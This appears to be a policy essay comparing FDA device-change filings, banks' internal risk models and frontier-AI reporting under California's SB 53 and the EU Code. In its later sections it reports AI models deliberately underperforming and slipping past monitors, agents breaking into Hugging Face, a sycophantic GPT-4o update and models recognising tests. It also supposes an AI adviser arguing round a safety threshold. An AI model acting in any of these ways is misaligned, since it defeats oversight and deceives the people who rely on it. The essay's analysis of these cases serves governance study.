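Companies keep changing their products after the first filing. A pump manufacturer switches plastics when a supplier closes, and an AI developer retrains its model every few weeks. Regulators can't review every change, so they usually let the company decide which ones are large enough to need a new filing. Here too, American device makers have the longest record of making these decisions.

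### The rule for medical devices

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", according to the federal rule quoted in FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). It also needs one for a major change in the device's intended use. The word "could" means that a company has to file when a significant effect is possible, even if it is unproven. This applies to improvements as well as dangers. The company may not sell the changed version until FDA clears it.

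FDA and manufacturers have long read "significantly" and "major" differently. FDA first tried to explain the terms in 1997. Its 2011 draft replacement created "such an uproar", according to the National Law Review, that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over. FDA said the 2017 version clarified its policy without changing it significantly. The argument was heated because a mistake in either direction can hurt a manufacturer. According to Wilson Sonsini, a new 510(k) can be slow and costly, but failing to file a required one can lead to a recall or to civil or criminal prosecution.

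FDA's flowcharts begin with the purpose of the change. If the manufacturer wants to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for example after reports of injuries, it probably has to file. Otherwise it works through separate charts for labelling, technology and materials. Most paths lead to a risk assessment, and the manufacturer should file if the change creates a new, unacceptable risk or significantly alters an existing one. If the assessment points to no filing, the manufacturer runs its routine tests and reconsiders the decision if a result is unexpected. But if the assessment finds that the change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must file even if the device passes every test.

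A small detail can decide whether a change needs a new filing. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer changes a catheter's material to one it already uses in another cleared catheter. If the manufacturer processes the material in the same way and both catheters have the same performance specifications, it only has to document the change. If the processing differs, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k), because the processing may affect how the body reacts to the material.

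FDA also addresses small changes that add up. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, not with any unfiled version in between, and should file once the cumulative effect reaches the threshold for a new filing. It should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. A developer that split an upgrade into monthly four-point changes would reach the threshold with the third change. However, each new clearance resets the baseline, so a predicate chain can still form.

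Software has its own guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). According to a summary of the draft version by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, developers usually don't need to file for a security patch that affects nothing else or a fix that returns the device to its cleared specifications. They probably need to file for a change that could create a hazardous situation or affect the device's clinical functioning.

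### The letter to file

A manufacturer that decides not to file writes an internal memo, often called a letter to file. FDA wants a signed memo that describes the change and the reason for it, compares the new version with the last cleared one, and analyses the relevant flowchart questions instead of only answering "yes" or "no".

One of FDA's sample memos concerns a tube for heart bypass surgery. The supplier has stopped making the tube's coated guidewire, so the company plans to use the same steel wire without the coating. The memo notes a small change in the wire's diameter, reports that the company checked for rust and manufacturing residue, and cites a previously cleared product with an uncoated wire of the same steel. A reader could check each of these points against another document.

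The company keeps the memo in its own records and doesn't send it to FDA, although FDA investigators can ask for it, perhaps years later. The agency may also learn of the change when the company next files a 510(k) for the device, because that filing should describe earlier unfiled changes of the kind the original submission covered. By then, patients may have been using the altered product for a long time. Because the memos aren't public, outsiders can't count them or work out how many of their conclusions are wrong.

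An AI system could draft such a memo in minutes, and a careful company could have it write one for every change, including minor ones that staff would otherwise leave undocumented. A company that has already decided not to file could just as quickly get a memo defending that decision. FDA's demand for detailed reasons used to make a doubtful memo laborious to write, but an AI system can now produce fluent reasoning with little effort. An investigator therefore learns less from the memo's prose than from the evidence behind it, such as test results and letters from suppliers.

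### High-risk devices and their supplements

Filing a change doesn't guarantee close scrutiny either. Makers of class III devices, which need premarket approval, can alter an approved device by filing a supplement to the original application. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, studied 373 devices that FDA approved between 2008 and 2019, along with their 10,776 supplements.

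| Type of supplement | Usual purpose | Share of supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New uses and some major design changes | 1.2% |
| 180-day | Major design changes and labelling | 16.7% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 11.5% |
| Special | Labelling that improves safety | 3.3% |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 67.3% |

Only panel-track supplements require clinical data. Of the 1,635 supplements that changed a device's design or components, 61% went through the real-time route for minor changes.

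A device can accumulate many supplements after its original approval. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) examined pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related devices from 1979 to 2012. Rome's Harvard thesis on the same subject, *FDA Premarket Approval Supplements and Medical Device Safety and Effectiveness* (2016), counts 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37% of the supplements changed the design, or roughly 28 design changes per original approval. Of the 64 supplements that FDA approved through the 180-day route from 2010 to 2012, only 15 included new clinical data. A doctor could therefore implant an approved pacemaker that differed considerably from the one tested in its original clinical trial.

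One such device was Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. FDA approved it through a 180-day supplement to an approval from the mid-1990s. The wire fractured in a small number of patients, which could make the defibrillator give needless shocks or fail to work. By October 2007, when Medtronic recalled it, doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide, and FDA had received reports of deaths in which a fracture may have played a part. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Lead* (2007) puts the recall in the most serious category. The supplement route didn't require a clinical trial, though a trial might have missed the fault too, since small studies can easily miss uncommon fractures.

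Dubin and colleagues found that devices with one more supplement a year had a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. This doesn't show that the changes caused the recalls. Doctors may use some devices more heavily, which would lead to more supplements and more recalls, and a manufacturer may file supplements to fix a product that already has problems.

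Better records could distinguish between these explanations. In 2010 FDA approved a supplement that changed the design of the bend relief in the HeartMate II heart pump, and in 2012 the pump had a Class I recall because bend reliefs were disconnecting. According to Dubin and colleagues, FDA's database doesn't link the two events. Without such links, neither a researcher nor an AI system can learn from old decisions which kinds of change tend to go wrong.

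### Approving changes in advance

Software makers need to update their products faster than regulators can review them. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve a set of future changes, and the tests they must pass, when it reviews the device itself. The current guidance for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. It keeps the three-part structure of the previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

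- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

Suppose a program finds nodules in lung scans, and its approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain it for two new scanners. The protocol requires a test on 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and the new version must find at least 92% of the nodules. If it does, the manufacturer can release it and record the result internally. Otherwise, the plan doesn't allow the release. Retraining the program for children's scans would fall outside the plan and probably need a new submission.

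In the 2024 version of its guidance, FDA warned that deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the final guidance also covers labelling and the modifications that still require a new submission.

A plan improves on a letter to file because the company commits to a test before it knows the result, so it can't choose a lenient test after seeing a bad score. The plan is also more visible, because in 2024 FDA recommended that public summaries include the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements. To limit drift, a company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that predates the planned changes, until a later 510(k) clears the changed version.

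The weakness is that reviewers have to judge tests for a product that doesn't exist yet. FDA therefore asks for a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. That suits a nodule detector better than a general-purpose language model, where one round of training can affect thousands of tasks. In August, FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

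### California's test and Europe's

SB 53 leaves each large developer to define "substantially modified" in a framework that the developer must then follow. A smaller frontier developer must also issue transparency reports on modified models but doesn't need a framework, so it may have no written test for which changes count.

Large developers can also rewrite their tests. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute appears to let a developer loosen its test and release an update under it before publishing the new wording. The statute does not require a developer to write or keep the equivalent of a letter to file.

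Measure 7.6 of the EU Code covers updates to the reports that developers send to the AI Office. The test is whether the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially. Propensities are the model's tendencies, such as how readily it helps with a harmful request. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through the tools it can use. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market.

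| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | A material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances |
| Who decides what the trigger means | Large developers, in their frameworks | The Code names the kinds of change, and the developer judges whether one is material |
| Deadline for a planned change | Before or at release | Before the change reaches the market |
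| Who receives the report | The public | The AI Office |

To help developers notice small changes, the Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" (Samwald et al.), which a developer can define by time, training compute, user access or the computing power the model uses when it answers. The developer must justify its trigger points in its framework. When the conditions of Measure 7.6 are met, it must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. An EU signatory should therefore have test results for an update even when it decides that no new report is due.

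The state's first scheduled review may not produce a common definition of "substantially modified". By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified". In December 2025, Curl warned that leaving definitions to lawsuits could lead to years of conflicting rulings. The legislature could define "substantially modified", and the attorney general could explain how the office interprets it.

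It is also unclear whose modifications trigger the duty to report. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed, objected that the original developer might owe a report when someone else modified its model, possibly without its knowledge. The post proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted law doesn't include one. Still, the duty falls on a developer that is "deploying" the modified version, so a developer that only released the original probably doesn't have to report. It is harder to tell whether the duty applies when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, because the developer then helps make the modified version available.

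### Five updates in one year

An invented example shows how much depends on the reading. In January, a large developer releases a frontier model with full reports in California and the EU. The model completes 40% of the tasks in a cyberattack test when it tries them, and it answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses the rest. The developer then makes five changes:

- In March it trains the model further on programming.
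- In May it adds a tool that lets the model run code.
- In July it gives the model more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer.
- In September, after complaints about needless refusals, it retrains the model to refuse less.
- In November it gives the model a new name.

Suppose the developer treats a ten-point rise on the attack test as substantial or material. On the narrow reading, it compares each version with the one just before and, in California, ignores changes to tools, inference compute and refusals. It can't ignore these changes in the EU, because the Code names propensities and affordances. On the broad reading, it compares each version with the last one it reported and counts all these changes in both places. Wherever refusals count, a doubling of the harmful requests the model answers is enough for a report.

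| Update | Attack tasks completed | Harmful requests answered | California, narrow | California, broad | EU, narrow | EU, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: further training | 46% | 5% | None | None | None | None |
| May: new tool | 53% | 5% | None | Transparency report | None | Updated report |
| July: more inference compute | 60% | 5% | None | None | None | None |
| September: weaker refusals | 60% | 20% | None | Transparency report | Updated report | Updated report |
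| November: new name | 60% | 20% | None | None | None | None |

Under the broad reading, the May update triggers a report because the score has risen 13 points since January. The July update does not, because it adds only seven points to the May figure.

If the attack test is a fair guide to what happens when the model answers a harmful request, 100 such requests in January would have led to five answers and two completed attacks. In December, they would have led to 20 answers and 12 completed attacks. This sixfold increase in completed attacks is the product of a 1.5-fold increase from greater capability and a fourfold increase from weaker refusals. On the narrow reading, Californians would not learn about either change from a required report.

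The narrow reading has some support in the statute. SB 53's rule for counting training compute mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that a modification is something a developer does to the model itself. A tool is separate software, and inference compute doesn't alter the model's parameters. The argument for a broader reading is that the report exists to inform the public about catastrophic risk, and that the legislature asked for a liberal construction. A court could accept either reading for the May and July updates. The September update is harder to exclude, because the developer retrained the model. The developer's only defence would be that its framework measures capability and ignores refusals, which is a poor way to measure the risk of misuse.

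In Europe, the AI Office should also receive an updated report at least every six months if this is one of the developer's most capable models. Because these reports are due on a schedule, they catch small changes that add up even when no single update looks material. The September report should catch them too, since a full assessment covers the model as it then stands.

The new name needs no report if nothing else changes. FDA likewise accepts simple documentation when a manufacturer changes only the company name on a label. But SB 53 also requires a report for a "new frontier model". A developer that advertises the November release as a new generation will find it awkward to argue that the model isn't new.

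FDA's rule would be much stricter. The developer made the first three changes to improve the model, so each would probably need a filing if the developer expected a significant improvement. The weaker refusals would need another because they could affect safety. If each review took four months, the reviews would together take more than a year. A plan approved in advance would suit the developer better. For example, its January report could allow updates that keep the attack score below 50% and harmful answers below 6% on named tests. The March update would then need only an internal record, and the May update would need a new report. SB 53 has no procedure for state approval of such a plan, but a large developer could write one into its framework.

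An AI adviser's answer will depend heavily on what it compares the update with. If an employee gives it only the latest list of changes and asks whether the update needs a report, it can defensibly answer "no" for five updates in a row. If the company also gives it the January report and asks what has changed since then, it can add up the differences with little extra work.

### Releases that companies called minor or experimental

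Some of the clearest public disputes concerned voluntary promises and date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. That March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it used experimental releases to gather feedback, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published the first card in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them.

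A developer might try a similar argument under SB 53, which doesn't count a release as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception fits a trial with 50 outside researchers, but much less so a chatbot open to the general public, whatever the developer calls the release.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". The company later said that the model was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with users. Those are sensible reasons to expect less risk, and under the EU Code they might help to show that a model is similarly safe. They would not determine whether a model is covered in California, where "frontier" depends on training compute and a new model can be covered even if the company already sells a better one.

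The same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. It later said it had not announced the change in advance because it expected a "fairly subtle update". The results of its standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. The update had changed the model's propensities, and it would probably not have counted as "substantially modified" under a framework that defined the term by capability scores alone.

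## Letting the company measure its own risk

Whether an update needs a new report often depends on the score from a test the developer runs. The developer usually chose both the test and the threshold. Large banks have had a similar freedom since the 1990s, when supervisors began to accept their own risk models. The banks' record is easier to check, because it is clear whether borrowers repaid their loans.

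### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum capital standards that its members write into their own laws. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, by Plosser and Santos, describes how these standards changed. The first accord sorted assets into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight, so a loan to a solid manufacturer needed as much capital as a loan to a failing airline. Under the second accord, a bank can use an internal risk model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much the borrower would owe at default, and what share of that amount the bank would lose.

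The bank supplies the estimates, but the Committee wrote the formula that turns them into capital. For a loan to a company, the capital required per euro lent is

**K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × M**

PD is the probability of default within a year, and LGD is the share lost in a default. *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and *M* adjusts for the length of the loan. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The formula estimates the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that it is expected only once in 1,000 years, then subtracts the share the bank expects to default anyway. The risk weight is 12.5 times K, so the capital is 8% of the risk-weighted amount.

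The table applies the formula to a €100 million, two-and-a-half-year loan on which the bank would lose 45% in a default.

| Estimated probability of default | Defaults in a very bad year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.0% | 114.9% | €9.2 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92.3% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 69.6% | €5.6 million |

If the bank lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about a quarter less capital for the same loan to the same company. Or it can hold the same €7.4 million in capital and lend about a third more.

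A bank can lower its estimate of default risk without inventing data. Its modellers decide how many years of history to use, how to group borrowers and how much weight to give the last recession, and an AI system could try 100 defensible combinations of these choices in an afternoon. If the resulting estimates centre on a true default probability of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, the lowest will be around 0.6%, which cuts the required capital by about a sixth. Supervisors must approve a bank's model and any major change to it, but they may not see the 99 versions that the bank didn't submit.

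### Predicted and actual defaults

Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, and its large banks moved their loans over in stages, so for several years a bank could measure some loans with its own model and others by the traditional method. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied this change using data on individual loans in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with the most to gain underreported it more. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Even at the low end of that range, a bank that estimates a default rate of 0.5% when the actual rate is 1% holds a quarter less capital than the formula would require for the actual rate.

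The financial crisis that began just as the new approach did does not seem to explain the low default estimates. A model built on calm years would have predicted too few defaults without any intent to understate risk. But a recession should have affected loans under both approaches, and *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of the German credit register, found no such error in the estimates for loans still under the traditional approach.

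Interest rates are also hard to reconcile with honest error. A 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach had much lower risk weights but defaulted more often and lost more money. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so the people who priced them apparently knew about risks that the regulatory model left out. The data can't show who inside a bank chose the low estimates or why, so the finding doesn't prove misrepresentation.

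### Several banks, one borrower

Defaults can take years to appear, but supervisors can get an earlier warning from syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company under the same contract. Each bank separately estimates the company's probability of default, and since the borrower is the same, any difference between the estimates must come from the banks.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the estimates that American banks reported to regulators for such loans. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held even after adjusting for each bank's usual level of optimism, so a bank's estimates tended to fall as its capital ran short. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Plosser and Santos found in 2014 that the difference in default probability for a whole portfolio could reach one percentage point. In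 the example above, lowering the estimate from 2% to 1% would reduce the required capital by about a fifth.

Comparing banks' risk estimates does not show which are right. Poorly capitalised banks might have given lower estimates because they knew something reassuring about their borrowers. If so, their estimates should have explained the interest rates on the loans at least as well as other banks' estimates did. Plosser and Santos found that these banks' estimates explained the rates less well, which suggests that they contained less information.

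### Trading risk and the London Whale

For trading, banks estimate value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. A bank that uses a 99% measure should exceed it on about two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Supervisors count these days, which are called exceptions. Until recently, a bank's capital requirement was three times its value-at-risk if it had four exceptions or fewer, and up to four times if it had more.

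*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used exceptions to detect underreporting. Banks had many more exceptions in the quarter after their equity fell, which means that they had set their value-at-risk too low. Underreporting was worse at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. Volatile markets alone would cause more exceptions, so the researchers also examined the step in the penalty scale, where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and found that banks' behaviour changed there too.

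JPMorgan Chase is the best-known case of a company benefiting from a change to its own risk model. Traders in its Chief Investment Office had built up such large positions in credit derivatives that one trader became known as the London Whale. In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk pushed the whole bank over an internal limit. Late that month the bank switched the office to a new model. The office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate investigation *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), although its positions had not shrunk. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

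The new model didn't cause the losses, and some staff sincerely believed that the old one overstated the risk. But JPMorgan's inquiry found that employees ran the new model in spreadsheets, copying data in by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. That error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The inquiry also found some evidence that pressure to get back under the limit had rushed the model's reviewers. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average value-at-risk in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Senate investigators found that the bank had told the Comptroller's office to expect a large drop in value-at-risk from the new model, and that the regulator didn't ask why.

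### What internal models get right

Banks can also exploit fixed risk weights. If every company loan requires the same capital, a bank can earn more per euro of capital by lending to riskier companies at higher interest rates. Internal models were meant to remove that incentive, and to some extent they did. The study of the German credit register found that banks using internal models adjusted their lending more closely to estimated risk than banks that kept fixed weights.

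Banks may also disagree about a borrower for good reasons. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data on banks that gave different default estimates for the same loan. Some of the disagreement came from differences in credit models. Loans on which banks disagreed more, whether because of their models, private information or incentives, also carried higher interest spreads, even after controls for borrower and loan risk. Lenders seem to treat at least part of the disagreement as real uncertainty, so a supervisor who forced every bank to report the same number would lose useful information.

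A model can rank borrowers well by risk and still underestimate the risk of every one. If it halves every default probability, the ranking doesn't change, but the bank has too little capital for the whole portfolio. In a research brief on their German results, Behn and colleagues report that banks' total credit risk rose after the reform, and they argue for simpler and more transparent rules. The evidence also fits a compromise in which banks use models to tell loans apart while a simple rule limits how far the total capital requirement can fall.

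### The output floor

The Basel Committee adopted a compromise in 2017 called the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, whatever its own models estimate.

A bank with €100 million in loans like the one in the table would usually have a floor of €72.5 million in risk-weighted assets, or €5.8 million in capital, because the standard weight for an unrated company is usually 100%. An honest estimate of a 1% probability of default would require €7.4 million in capital. Halving that estimate would lower the requirement to €5.6 million without the floor and €5.8 million with it, so the bank would keep about seven-eighths of the saving. The floor therefore limits models that greatly understate risk much more than those that moderately understate it.

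The EU began applying the floor in January 2025 at 50%. It stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and unrated companies after that. The UK starts in January 2027 at 60% and also reaches 72.5% in 2030. The United States has no 72.5% floor in force, but the Collins Amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to meet the standard requirement even when their models give a lower figure, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop banks from using internal models for credit risk. Banks fought the plan, and the regulators began rewriting it.

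### How AI developers choose tests and thresholds

Frontier developers have more freedom than banks. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer's framework under California's SB 53 must address how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and makes sure staff follow the framework. The statute doesn't specify a test or a score.

| | Bank with an internal model | Frontier developer in California |
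|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Default probability from its own model | Results of tests it selects |
| Rule that turns the estimate into a duty | Basel formula | Thresholds in its own framework |
| Approval of the method | Supervisor must approve it | None required |
| Consequence of a high estimate | More capital | Stronger safeguards or a later release |
| Limit on a low estimate | Output floor or standard requirement | None |

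An output floor needs a standard measure to compare with the company's own, and frontier AI has no agreed one. Without it, an ordinary technical choice can decide the result. In a hypothetical cyberattack test, a model completes 6% of the tasks when it gets one attempt at each, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards at 20%. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, ten attempts at each would raise the score to about 46%. One attempt may fairly test what a casual user could do, but a criminal would try again. An AI adviser told to avoid the threshold could make a plausible-sounding case for counting only the first attempt.

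A developer can guard against some of this by setting performance levels in advance and treating a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does. Under the framework, passing some of the tests can't establish that a model has reached a threshold without further evidence, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" on everything available. A developer can use such judgment to correct for a misleading test, but also to excuse an inconvenient score. OpenAI says it has sometimes used this discretion cautiously, treating a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

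OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra shows that companies don't always understate their own risk. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework. The rating restricted OpenAI's own work. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), safeguards applied even to internal use, and staff had to pause work that didn't yet comply with them. Unlike a bank reporting that its loans are likely to default, though, a developer reporting a high score for hacking skill has something to gain, because the score partly advertises its model.

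The bank studies suggest that bias in AI developers' assessments should be greatest when a delay would cost the most and when the test allows the most discretion. Nobody has yet compared enough launches to test this.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In February 2026, OpenAI was in a dispute over how a safety rule it had written applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it had tested itself. The Midas Project, the watchdog that brought the complaint, argued that a high cybersecurity rating triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI called the rule's wording "ambiguous." According to Fortune, the company said it required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy.

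In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it calls its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks divide the risks differently.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
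|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties | Sets OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law |
| Risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Tiers 1 to 3, but none for manipulation | High and Critical |

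On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new allegation from the Midas Project that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year. Since publishing the new framework, the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The Midas Project emphasized loss of control most, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The Preparedness Framework has no category for this risk, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

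OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated the models, but on the other scale. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for self-improvement.

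Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them. The case therefore depends on what OpenAI promised, and its framework is less definite than the allegation implies. The framework says that OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers before accepting a model's remaining risk, but it doesn't clearly promise to publish the tier each model receives. There is no tier to publish for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI could have assigned the other tiers internally without publishing them.

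The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. The framework says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from that risk and documents the results in a transparency report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in that report. If OpenAI made the assessment, readers should be able to find its conclusion there, whatever the company calls it.

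The Astra system card reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model belongs in tier 2 for loss of control if it matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. Getting past monitors sometimes might not amount to evading detection reliably, so whether the model belongs in tier 2 is a close question. The card doesn't give OpenAI's answer.

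If a court found one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. It would cost OpenAI almost nothing to publish the tiers, or to amend the framework to say that the Preparedness ratings replace them, although it would have to publish and justify the amendment. A bank, by contrast, must report to its supervisor on the scale the supervisor approved.

The dispute was still unresolved in early December. OpenAI amended the Astra card six times in September, but risk tiers don't appear in its log of changes. In November, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra under the Preparedness Framework again, at Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

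The attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't rest on SB 53, so it may never settle whether the framework required published tiers. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) does allege that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI itself asked for stronger rules in August, arguing that California's law should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

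### Checking AI risk estimates without a record of losses

Risk estimates are harder to check at a frontier AI developer than at a bank. A bank that predicts a 0.5% default rate on 10,000 loans expects 50 defaults. If 100 borrowers default, and no recession explains it, the bank's model is almost certainly wrong. Frontier developers have no comparable record for the risks that matter most. OpenAI's framework covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. If a developer put the chance of such an incident at one in 1,000 a year and the true chance were one in 50, there would still be about a 90% chance of no incident in five years. By then the developer would have replaced the AI model many times.

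Even the test results are less dependable than a bank's data, because a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a borrower's finances don't change when the bank examines them. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. An honest developer could therefore choose sensible tests and thresholds and still underestimate the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability.

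For common, less serious harms, developers can do something close to what bank supervisors do. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final reply in each, and counted how many replies broke its rules. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real record. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecast it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. Supervisors ask banks to keep old predictions for this reason.

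OpenAI also revises its tests and grading methods, so it warns readers that they generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. To allow comparison, it runs older models on the current tests and prints the results side by side. JPMorgan could have done the same in its 2012 accounts by showing both value-at-risk figures, and investors would have seen that the model had changed while the positions stayed the same.

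Near misses might eventually give regulators data they can track over time. Supervisors could count losses of control during testing, such as the 80 or more in the attorney general's complaint, much as they count exceptions in trading. But an exception has a fixed definition, and a bank can have at most one each trading day. A regulator can learn little from a count of 80 without knowing how many tests the developer ran and what it counted as losing control. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

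## When the developer's own model does the compliance work

Monitoring AI agents closely produces more records than people can read, so developers already give part of the monitoring to AI models. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) want AI to take over far more of the work that regulation requires. The two legal researchers disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that automation would make that choice less painful.

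### The case for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to do most of the compliance work that happens on a computer. A system could attack another model to find its weaknesses, run safety benchmarks, follow changes in the law, turn a new rule into office procedures, file transparency reports and answer a regulator's letters. It couldn't guard a data centre, and it couldn't save much on a rule that requires people to do the attacking, or one that makes a developer wait six months before publishing a model's parameters.

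Cost is one of the main objections to regulation. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. If AI does the same work for less, lawmakers can get the same safety for less money or more safety for the same money. Companies may still object to what a rule makes them do, but O'Keefe thinks that argument is more useful than one about cost.

Small firms may gain most from using AI for compliance work. In Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier's podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (2026), Frazier estimates that a startup, which typically spends about $55,000 a month in total, might pay outside lawyers $5,000 to update a privacy policy.

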